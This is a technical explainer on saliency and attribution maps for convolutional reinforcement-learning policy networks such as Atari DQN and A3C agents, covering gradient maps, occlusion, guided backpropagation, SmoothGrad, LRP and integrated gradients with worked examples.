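# Saliency and attribution maps for convolutional policy networks

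## Policy networks and the maps drawn over their input

A convolutional policy network is a neural network that takes an image, such as a video game frame, and outputs a preference for each action available to the player. A saliency map is a heat map of how much each region of that image matters to a chosen output of the network. Researchers draw these maps because even a small network contains several hundred thousand unlabelled learned numbers, which makes it hard to interpret directly. The maps came from work on image classifiers, which name what a picture shows, and researchers make them for game-playing agents by similar procedures, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) observe in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. How much a map reveals about an agent is less settled and depends largely on the question it is used to answer.

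### How an agent learns to act

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and reward instead of by labelled examples. At each time step the agent receives the state of its environment (or a partial view of that state, called an observation), picks an action and collects a reward. In an Atari game the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy is the rule that leads from what it receives to what it does, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

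R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) used a discount factor γ of 0.99 in its Atari experiments, so a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now.

Agents of this kind usually learn to estimate returns as well as to act. The value function estimates the return from the current state if the agent follows its policy. A Q-value is the estimated return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which outputs one Q-value for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some random moves for exploration. A DQN is not strictly a policy network, because it outputs estimated returns rather than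 action probabilities, but choosing the action with the highest Q-value defines a policy. Much of the work on saliency maps for agents concerns networks of this type.

An actor-critic network outputs both a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic. After the agent acts, the training algorithm compares the return with the critic's estimate. It makes the action more probable in similar situations if the return was higher than the estimate, and less probable if it was lower. It also moves the estimate toward the return. In the A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) agents that Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2016, the actor and critic share every layer except the last, so both use the same filters.

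### One frame through the network

The DQN of 2013 is small enough to follow in full, and some of the A3C agents used the same layers with an actor and a critic on top. An Atari screen measures 210 × 160 pixels in colour. Mnih and colleagues convert it to greyscale, shrink it and crop it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so they stack the last four. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers.

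The agent also skips frames, receiving only every fourth one and repeating its last action in between. In Space Invaders this made the lasers vanish from the input because of the timing of their blinking, so the experimenters switched to every third frame for that game. A person who watches the screen may therefore see objects that never reached the network, and no map over the input can mark them.

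The first layers are convolutions. A filter (or kernel) is a small grid of learned weights that slides across the image. At each stop, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The weights stay the same at every stop, so a filter that responds to a ball on the left of the screen can respond to one on the right. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map or channel, with one number per position. If the input is i pixels wide, the filter k pixels wide, and the filter moves s pixels at a time (the stride), the new grid has a width of

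⌊(i − k)/s⌋ + 1.

In the Atari network, the first layer has 16 filters of 8 × 8 with a stride of 4, and each filter spans all four frames of the stack. The formula gives (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20, so the layer produces 16 channels of 20 × 20. A rectifier (ReLU) then replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this between them, two successive layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The second layer applies 32 filters of 4 × 4 with a stride of 2, producing 32 channels of 9 × 9, and is also followed by a ReLU. Many other networks also include pooling, which shrinks a channel by taking the average or maximum over small windows.

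The 9 × 9 grids still record roughly where things are. Each position depends on a patch of 20 × 20 pixels in the original frame, and neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart. That correspondence ends at the next layer, which is dense (fully connected). Each of its 256 units takes a weighted sum of all 2,592 numbers in the 32 channels, with its own weight for each number. This layer has about 660,000 weights, compared with about 12,000 in the two convolutional layers together.

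From the 256 units an actor-critic network computes its outputs. For each action there is a logit, a raw score that may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "left", "right" and "stay" into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the agent draws its action from these. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a change to the image that adds 5 to all three leaves the policy unchanged. This is one reason it matters which output a map explains. The value estimate comes from one further unit, without a softmax. The games in the 2013 experiments allowed between 4 and 18 actions, so an actor-critic version outputs 5 to 19 numbers.

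A 2015 version of the DQN had three convolutional layers and played 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The researchers used the same architecture for every game but trained new weights for each, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. Any map therefore describes one set of trained weights. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used agents that take in a single 80 × 80 frame at a time instead of a frame stack. A recurrent layer of 256 units carries information forward from earlier frames. A map over the current frame leaves out whatever this memory supplies, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

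### The derivative of an output with respect to a pixel

After training, the weights are fixed, so each output is a function f of the 28,224 input numbers. The derivative of f with respect to pixel i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel alone becomes slightly brighter. If the derivative of the "left" logit with respect to some pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. The derivative describes only small changes, so it is a poor predictor of the effect of erasing the ball. The gradient of an output is the full list of its derivatives, and the gradients of several outputs form a table called the Jacobian.

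Backpropagation computes the gradient in one forward and one backward pass, whereas estimating it by nudging each input number in turn would mean rerunning the network 28,224 times. During the forward pass, the program stores every intermediate result. It then works backward from the chosen output toward the input, calculating how sensitive the output is to each unit. By the chain rule, it multiplies the output's sensitivity to each later unit that the current unit feeds into by that later unit's sensitivity to the current one, then adds the products. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged where the incoming number was positive and becomes zero where it was negative.

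A small case, which the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through, has two inputs in place of thousands:

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm, which contributes 1/x₁ = 0.5 to the derivative, and through the product, which contributes x₂ = 5, for a total of 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through the product, which contributes x₁ = 2, and through the sine, which contributes −cos 5 (about −0.28), for a total of about 1.72. One backward pass computes both derivatives, and it would compute all of them for any number of inputs.

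The amount of computation the backward method needs hardly depends on the number of inputs. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, computing the gradient of one output typically takes two to three times as much computation as the function itself, and always less than six times. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the usual figure as about four to five. In a timing test with a function of 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as one evaluation of the function, and the nudging method took almost 29 times as long. The backward method needs extra memory because the program has to keep the intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. Each further output also needs its own backward pass.

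Training also uses backpropagation, but to compute the derivatives of an error with respect to the weights. Software that can train a network can therefore also compute a gradient over its input pixels with very little extra work, which helps explain why the earliest and simplest saliency maps use this gradient.

### What a map looks like, and three things people ask of it

A saliency map is the size of the input, or can be stretched to that size, and holds one number for each location. Laid over the frame as colour, it looks like a glow on parts of the screen. Greydanus and colleagues compute the numbers by blurring small regions, not from derivatives. They overlay the map for the policy in blue and the map for the value estimate in red on the game picture, and combine the pictures into videos. In a frame of Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to knock out a wall of bricks,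 the blue may lie on the ball and paddle while the red lies on a gap in the wall.

People bring at least three different questions to such a picture:

- Which pixels would change the output if someone nudged them?
- Which pixels is the output owed to?
- What is the agent trying to do?

The gradient measures how the output would change if a pixel were changed slightly, and computing it requires only the network and the frame. Attributing an output to the input pixels also requires a reference input, called the baseline, such as an all-black frame. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* makes the same distinction between methods. Gradient-only methods indicate whether changing a pixel would change the prediction, whereas path-attribution methods take the difference between the predictions for the actual image and the baseline and divide it among the pixels.

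A sensitivity map and an attribution map can disagree completely, even for a network simple enough to understand fully. Suppose the output is 3a + b, where pixel a is black (0) and pixel b is bright (0.9). A small change to a has three times the effect of the same change to b, so the sensitivity map is brightest at a. The output is 0.9, and an attribution map with an all-black baseline assigns all of it to b. Both maps are correct, but a reader who does not know which kind is shown can easily mistake one for the other, because both are patches of colour over a picture.

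Of the three questions, most people care about what the agent is trying to do. Accurate answers to the other two are not enough to answer it. For example, red on the gap in the Breakout wall does not establish that the agent has learned to aim the ball through the gap.

### How a policy differs from an image classifier

A policy's output affects the inputs it receives next, whereas a classifier's label has no effect on the next photograph. Atrey and colleagues describe this loop for a game. The program keeps a game state, usually hidden from the agent, and renders it as pixels. The network turns the pixels into logits, which determine an action, and the action changes the game state from which the next frame is rendered. Behaviour results from many passes through this loop. A saliency map covers one step of it, from pixels to the network's outputs.

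An agent's actions affect which frames there are to explain. Mnih and colleagues point out that if an agent's best action is to move left, frames from the left side of the screen will dominate its experience. Rewards may also arrive thousands of steps after the actions that earned them, so the frame in which the agent made a decision may contain no sign of what the decision was for.

Over 30 frames of the game Seaquest, for example, the network's value estimate jumps when an enemy appears at the left, peaks when the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and falls back to roughly its old level once the enemy is gone. A map for any one of those frames would mark what the estimate depends on at that moment, but it would not show the sequence of spotting, firing and hitting, which unfolds across the frames.

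A policy network's outputs are also harder to interpret than a classifier's. When a classifier outputs "greyhound", a person can at least check whether the map highlights the dog. The action "left" doesn't refer to an object, and there may be several good reasons to move left. Q-values add another ambiguity because each one reflects both how good the current state is and how good the action is in that state, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) describe in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. The map may therefore highlight a region because it is relevant to how well the game is going, even if it has no influence on which action has the highest value.

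Research on explaining such agents now separates these levels. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a single action in a given situation, a particular sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. A map computed from one frame bears most directly on a single action, whereas "it aims for the gap" is a claim about at least a sequence.

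## The gradient saliency map and where it came from

The most direct way to map one output over one frame is to compute the output's derivative with respect to every pixel and colour each pixel by the derivative's size. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this gradient saliency map its usual form, for networks that classify photographs. Researchers had already used derivatives to explain several other kinds of classifier. They had also drawn "saliency maps" of neural networks since the mid-1990s, but those maps measured other things.

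### Earlier maps and earlier derivatives

*Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) used PET scans, which measure brain activity indirectly in small cubes called voxels. There were two sets of 64 scans, and each set came from eight people scanned eight times. In one set, the subjects moved their eyes at different rates, and a small network learned to predict the rate from the scan. In the other, they either rested or performed a finger exercise, and a network learned to tell which. Each eye-movement scan had 34,863 usable voxels, so the inputs outnumbered the examples by more than 500 to one.

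The researchers defined the saliency of a voxel as the change in the training error when that voxel is missing from the input:

δEᵢ = E(input i removed) − E(all inputs present),

where E is the error over the whole training set. The definition calls for retraining the network after every removal, which would have meant 34,863 training runs. Mørch and colleagues argued that with so many correlated inputs the loss of one hardly changes the best weights. They therefore skipped the retraining and estimated the change in error from its first and second derivatives. The estimates looked almost identical to directly computed values, and the first derivative alone was nearly enough. The directly computed values also left out the retraining, however, so the comparison did not test that assumption.

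The most salient voxels lay in the visual cortex for the eye movements and in the primary sensory-motor cortex for the finger exercise, as a neurologist would expect. But this method produces only one map for all the scans in a set, and it requires the correct answers because the map is computed from the network's error. A gradient saliency map is computed from an output, needs no correct answer and differs from one image to the next. The survey *Feature Saliency Measures* describes another method, ranking each input by the size of the weights leading out of it, which also gives the same result for every image.

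Baluja and Pomerleau (1995), in *Using the Representation in a Neural Network's Hidden Layer for Task-Specific Focus*, used the term for a working part of a network in a robot vehicle that follows a road. Their method relies on the hidden layer, the units between input and output. If a network learns only to locate the lane marking, its few hidden units will mostly encode what that task requires. The researchers attached extra outputs to the hidden units and trained these outputs to predict the next camera image, without letting the prediction error alter the hidden units. The extra outputs cannot predict what the hidden units do not encode, such as a passing car. When the next image arrives, the program compares it with the prediction, treats the matching pixels as important, and suppresses the others before the network processes the image.

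The benefit depended on how cluttered the images were. In one of two toy tasks in Baluja and Pomerleau's *Using a Saliency Map for Active Spatial Selective Attention*, the network had to locate a tilted line while a second line that looked the same appeared at random. The average error was 2.6 units with the map and 8.1 without it, out of a possible 49. When there were no distracting lines in training or testing, the map slightly increased the error, from 1.0 to 1.3. Baluja's *Using Expectation to Guide Processing* reports a road test on about 1,200 images of 30 × 32 pixels, taken from a vehicle driving around Pittsburgh. The method improved the estimated position of the lane marking by 20%.

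This early map was therefore made for a control network, like the maps in later work on agents. However, its purpose was to change the network's input, and its calculation does not use any derivative of the steering output. A pixel can score highly because the hidden units make it easy to predict, whether or not changing it would alter the steering.

The derivative of an output appears in Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which a journal published in 2010. They wanted to know which features mattered for one particular example, as opposed to the dataset as a whole. For a classifier that outputs a probability p of belonging to a class, they defined the explanation vector at an example x₀ as the gradient of that probability:

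η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀.

Their largest test used 6,512 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and a model that predicted whether a compound causes mutations. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures were toxic and five were detoxifying. Nine of the ten toxic substructures had mostly positive derivatives, and all five detoxifying ones had negative derivatives. Explaining each compound separately also revealed an exception that an average over all compounds would have hidden. A substructure called an epoxide usually makes a molecule mutagenic, but steroids are immune to it, and its derivatives were just below zero for steroids containing it.

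Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful derivative. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth stand-in to the classifier's labels and differentiated it to get an explanation vector. On handwritten twos and eights, the stand-in disagreed with the original classifier on 2% of test examples. Changing the image of a two along its explanation vector sometimes turned it into an eight by filling in the missing strokes. But the stand-in is fitted only to labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label get the same explanation even if they work differently inside. Backpropagation through a neural network avoids this problem because it differentiates the network itself.

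Another problem, which neural networks share, is that the explanation vector is zero where the probability reaches its maximum, and so where the classifier is most certain. Baehrens and colleagues suggested using second derivatives at these points. Second derivatives can show that a feature is relevant, but not whether to raise or lower it, and they do not help where the probability is flat.

### From a linear score to a map

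Simonyan and colleagues begin with a classifier for which a map is easy to justify. Suppose the score of class c is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S_c(I) = w_cᵀI + b_c.

Here I is the image written as one long list of numbers, w_c is a list of weights of the same length, and b_c is a constant. The size of each weight measures how important its pixel is to the class, and the map is a picture of the weights.

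A convolutional network is not linear. Near a particular image I₀, however, a linear function approximates it, and the first-order Taylor expansion provides that function:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + wᵀ(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀.

If we collect the constant terms into one number b, this has the same form as the linear classifier, wᵀI + b, except that w now depends on the image.

Two steps turn w into a picture. The first discards the sign of every entry. The second applies to colour images, which have a red, a green and a blue number at each position, and keeps only the largest of the three sizes:

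M(i, j) = maxₖ |w(i, j, k)|, with k running over the colour channels.

Derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.3 at one position thus become a brightness of 0.7. The same method applied to the Atari network would take the maximum over the four stacked frames, which would hide which frame mattered. For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the results from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

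An image of two grey pixels, a and b, is enough to try this out. Let a tiny network with one ReLU compute the score

S = 2·max(0, 2a − b) + b.

At a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the ReLU's input is 0.6, which it passes on, and the score is 1.6. Brightening a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.04. Brightening b by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.02 through the ReLU and raises it by 0.01 through the last term. The gradient is (4, −1), and the saliency map is (4, 1). The map correctly shows that pixel a has more influence, but it no longer shows that the two pixels act in opposite directions.

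The approximation is exact for small changes here but fails for large ones. With a slope of 4, erasing pixel a (setting it to 0) should lower the score by 2.0, but the actual drop is 1.2 because the ReLU switches off before a reaches 0, and a has no effect after that. On another image, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the ReLU is already off. The gradient is then (0, 1), so the same network's map has its bright and dark pixels swapped.

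Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score S_c, not the probability that the softmax computes from it. Their reason appears in a companion method, which generates an artificial image to represent a whole class. Starting from a blank image, the program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. If it maximised the probability instead, it could succeed by lowering the scores of other classes without making the image look any more like class c. The researchers tried this too, and the results were "not visually prominent".

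The same choice arises with an agent. With two actions, whose logits are z₁ and z₂, the derivative of the first action's probability p with respect to a pixel x is

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂(z₁ − z₂)/∂x.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the derivatives nearly vanish when one action is almost certain, as they did for Baehrens and colleagues. Rescaling the colours makes the map visible again, but it then shows the sensitivity of the difference between the two logits. A map of z₁ alone avoids mixing the actions, but it may highlight a region that raises both logits equally and so has no effect on the choice.

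### Locating the object in a photograph

Simonyan and colleagues noted that the pixels with large derivatives are those that need the least change to affect the score the most, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object. They tested this in the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a yearly image-recognition competition. Entrants had five guesses to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. They had trained the network on 1.2 million photographs labelled by content but not by the location of the objects.

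The gradient map was the first step in a longer procedure:

1. The program took the pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency, the top twentieth, as a sample of the object's colours.
2. It took the pixels below the 30% quantile as a sample of the background's colours.
3. An existing program, GraphCut, used both samples to divide the whole picture into object and background.
4. The largest connected piece of object determined the box.

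The program repeated this for each of the network's five most likely classes. Its error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on object positions. The researchers' 2012 entry had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset, even though it had also been trained on object positions.

The result shows that large derivatives fall on or near the object often enough to be useful. The improvement over the 2012 entry is harder to credit to the maps, because the newer entry also used a different kind of classifier, and the task includes naming the object. The outline also depended heavily on GraphCut, which Simonyan and colleagues added because the map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head.

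The contest compares each box with the position of the object, so its results do not show that the bright pixels are the network's reasons for its answer. A network may recognise an object by its surroundings, such as a boat by the water around it, and an accurate map would then highlight the water and score lower. A map that traced the most prominent thing in each picture would score well, even if it had little to do with the network.

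### Covering parts of the picture

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network uses the object or its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the network at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. Plotting the probability at each position gives a map whose low values mark the regions the network needed.

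In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, covering a wheel had the greatest effect. Zeiler and Fergus concluded from such examples that the network was locating the objects. The test can also reveal that a network relies on the background instead of the object. In *Visualizing the processing in the input*, lecture notes on deep learning, Fleuret covers parts of a photograph of a penguin and finds that the ice matters a lot and the penguin does not.

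Covering a region measures the effect of a large change directly, so it does not depend on the linear approximation. In the two-pixel example, it would find the true drop of 1.2 when pixel a goes dark. But it takes far more computation than a gradient. Fleuret moves a 32 × 32 pixel square two pixels at a time, which takes 9,409 (97 × 97) runs of the network for a 224 × 224 image. The square also adds a flat grey patch with sharp edges to the image, and the patch itself may cause part of the drop in probability.

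### Three backward passes that differ at the ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus also wanted to see what excites the units in the middle of a network. Their tool was a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers in reverse. After passing an image through the network, they chose one active unit in some layer and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then carried this single activation back down to the pixels, layer by layer:

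- At a pooling layer that takes the maximum over small windows, the deconvnet returns each value to the position where the maximum had been. The forward pass records these positions, which the researchers call switches.
- At a ReLU, it sets negative values to zero.
- At a convolution, it applies the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally.

The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph with some structures exaggerated. One set of photographs that strongly activated the same channel seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that the channel responded to grass in the background.

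The grey square provided a check on these pictures. When it covered the region that appeared in a channel's reconstruction, the channel's activity fell strongly. This is better evidence than the reconstruction's resemblance to a recognisable object, because it comes from changing the input and measuring the result. But a reconstruction shows only what one channel responds to, which may not be what the network's answer depends on. In the car photograph, the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the answer depended most on the wheel.

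A deconvnet carries out almost the same calculation as backpropagation, as Simonyan and colleagues showed by comparing the two layer by layer. Both apply the flipped filters at a convolution and send the signal to the position of the maximum at a pooling layer. They differ only at the ReLU. Let s be the number that entered a ReLU during the forward pass, and let g be the signal that reaches it from above during the backward pass. Backpropagation passes g on if s was positive, while the deconvnet passes g on if g is positive, whatever s was.

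Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions in a method they call guided backpropagation. It passes g on only if s and g are both positive. Four units are enough to show every case:

| Number entering the ReLU (s) | Signal from above (g) | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
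| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the unit was active and lowered the chosen output. Backpropagation keeps that information, and the other two methods discard it. In the third row, the unit was inactive, so a small change to it could not affect anything above, yet the deconvnet still passes the signal through. Guided backpropagation keeps only units that were active and raised the output.

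Springenberg and colleagues needed the new rule because their network had no pooling layers and therefore no switches, which the deconvnet uses to tie its picture to the particular image. Without switches, the deconvnet's reconstructions from the higher layers had no recognisable structure, whereas guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures with or without switches. The Atari network in the previous section has no pooling layers either, so the deconvnet would have the same difficulty there.

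Only the first of the three methods computes the derivative of the output. Springenberg and colleagues describe the other two as computing an "imputed version" of the gradient. Guided maps are sharper, but their values are not the rates at which the output changes with each pixel, so they can't predict the effect of even a small change. They also tend to omit regions that count against the chosen output, which matters for an agent deciding whether to approach or retreat. Springenberg and colleagues judged the methods by how clean the images looked, which left open whether a clean image reflects what the network has learned. Later researchers tested this by randomising the weights.

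### Why raw gradients are noisy, and what averaging does

A raw gradient map usually looks like scattered bright dots, denser around the object than elsewhere. The derivatives are exact, so the dots are not calculation errors. Fleuret attributes them to the local irregularity of the network's response, and reproduces a demonstration from *SmoothGrad* (2017) by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues. They added a faint random pattern to a photograph in small steps and tracked the derivatives at a single pixel. The last image looked the same as the first to a person, and the network classified every image correctly. But the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

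The two-pixel network behaves in the same way near the point where its ReLU switches. With b = 0.40, the gradient is (4, −1) at a = 0.21 and (0, 1) at a = 0.19. This imperceptible change in brightness turns a map dominated by pixel a into one that omits it. The Atari network has 8,992 ReLU outputs in its two convolutional layers alone, and a slight change to a frame can switch many of them on or off.

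SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, replaces the gradient at one image with an average over many slightly different images:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ).

M is the ordinary gradient map, n is the number of samples, and each εᵢ is a fresh pattern of random noise with standard deviation σ. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the maps were sharper when σ was between 10% and 20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel. Fleuret averages the maps from a hundred noisy copies, with σ at 25% of the range, and details such as a dog's ears and a car's wheels become visible. The amount of computation grows with the number of copies, since each needs its own forward and backward pass.

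The average describes typical sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the image rather than at that exact image, so the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it slightly less precise as a local attribution. The raw gradient, though noisy, is the correct map for seeing how the agent would respond to a tiny change in this exact frame. The average is more useful for a general impression of which regions matter in similar frames, provided that the network responds sensibly to noisy frames, which an agent trained on clean game screens may never have received.

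The result also depends on whether the program takes absolute values before or after averaging. Fleuret's code adds up the signed gradients and takes absolute values at the end, whereas *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes averaging normalised saliency maps. At the switching point of the two-pixel network (a = 0.2, b = 0.4), about half the noisy copies have the gradient (4, −1) and half have (0, 1). Averaging the signed gradients gives about (2, 0), so pixel b vanishes from the map even though the score is sensitive to it in every copy. Taking absolute values first gives about (2, 1). Two people who both report using SmoothGrad can publish different maps of the same network.

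The picture also depends on how the derivatives are converted to colours. A few pixels often have derivatives far above the rest, so Smilkov and colleagues discuss capping the extreme values first. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background. For white digits on a black background, the sign was worth keeping because a positive derivative meant evidence for the digit.

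As with guided backpropagation, the evidence for the improvement is mostly visual. *SmoothGrad* reports that averaging makes the maps more coherent for guided backpropagation and for integrated gradients, a method that divides an output among the pixels. Adding noise to the training images also sharpened the maps, and combining this with averaging gave the clearest ones. However, training with noise produces a different network, so the clearer map no longer describes the original network.

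## Dividing an output among its inputs

Attribution in the narrow sense divides an output into signed shares, one for each input. A network with two inputs is enough to show why the derivative cannot supply these shares by itself:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂).

The function's output is 0 when both inputs are 0, rises as they grow, and stays at 1 once x₁ + 0.5·x₂ reaches 1. At the point (2, 1) that sum is 2.5, so a slight change to either input would leave the output at 1, and the gradient is (0, 0). Yet the output is 1 higher than at (0, 0), and only the inputs differ, so together they must account for the whole difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-input version of this function to show that a gradient can be zero even when the input accounts for a change in the output.

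A more direct test sets each input to zero in turn, much as Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph. The output falls from 1 to 0.5 without x₁ and stays at 1 without x₂, so the drops are (0.5, 0) and half of the output is unexplained. The input x₂ gets no credit because x₁ alone brings the output to 1, even though x₂ would bring it to 0.5 on its own.

Sensitivity and contribution also differ when nothing levels off, as they did for the output 3a + b. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of putting x₁ dollars into one investment and x₂ into another, which together will be worth C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ dollars in ten years. If an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000, although another dollar would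 earn far more in the second.

### Gradient times input

The simplest way to get from sensitivities to contributions is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For the investments, this gives the correct values, 105,000 and 10,000. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the current input and zero.

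In the two-input network, that assumption holds at some points and fails at others. At (0.4, 0.4), the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (1, 0.5). The products are (0.4, 0.2), which add up to the output, and each equals the drop in output when its input is set to zero. At (2, 1), the gradient is zero, so both products are zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues found the same weakness in a network that reads strings of 200 DNA letters and detects whether two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, occur together. In the example they show, gradient times input missed GATA, but their method, DeepLIFT, picked out both patterns. DeepLIFT also runs the network on a baseline input. It replaces the slope at each nonlinear step with the difference between the step's outputs in the two runs divided by the difference between its inputs. In the two-input network with baseline (0, 0), the number entering the ReLU falls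 from 1 to −1.5 and the number leaving it falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is 1/2.5 = 0.4, where the slope was 0, and the shares are 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Maps made with gradient times input often look sharper than gradient maps, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Multiplying by the image adds the image's own outlines to the map, and Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from those outlines.

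### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and hand it back through the network one layer at a time. The amount that a unit holds is its relevance. The output unit starts with relevance equal to the output itself, and each unit k then passes its relevance Rₖ down to the units that feed it. Unit i receives from it

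Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight between the two. The numerator is what unit i sent to unit k on the forward pass, and the denominator is what all the units sent together. A unit that feeds several others adds up what it gets back from each.

No relevance appears or disappears on the way, so every layer holds the same total:

f(x) = Σ R (last layer) = … = Σ R (pixels).

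Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law, and they warn that many different divisions satisfy it, including some that make no sense. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and received 3 from one input and −1 from another. The formula above returns 3 and −1. A rule that divides the relevance in proportion to absolute sizes returns 1.5 and 0.5, which also add to 2. But under that rule, the input that counted against the output appears to support it.

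Later users have chosen among several rules. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) describes one that weights the positive contributions by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 to keep the total constant. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two inputs in the example receive 4 and −2. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) extends the method to residual networks, in which a layer's input also bypasses the layer, and uses a rule that ignores negative weights. That rule would give 2 and 0. All four divisions conserve relevance, so readers need to know which rule produced a layer-wise relevance propagation map to interpret its colours.

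Most units add a learned constant, the bias, to their weighted sum. Shrikumar et al. and Ancona et al. proved that if the denominator includes the bias, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. In the two-input network at (2, 1), the rule assigns (0, 0) to the inputs and the whole relevance of 1 to the constant at the start of the formula. The Atari network's only nonlinear steps before its logits are ReLUs, so the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input there too.

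### Integrated gradients

The slope at (2, 1) is zero, but somewhere between (0, 0) and (2, 1) the output rose from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore collect the gradient along the whole way. For an input x and a baseline x′, the integrated gradient of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the picture fades in from black. The integral is the average derivative over this series of pictures, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel. The same formula works with a hidden layer's activations in place of the pixels.

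In the two-input network with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2α, α). The number entering the ReLU is 1 − 2.5α, which stays positive until α reaches 0.4. The gradient is (1, 0.5) up to that point and (0, 0) afterwards, so the average gradient over the path is (0.4, 0.2). Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 2 and 1, gives shares of (0.8, 0.2).

These add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at (2, 1) and (0, 0). This is completeness:

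Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

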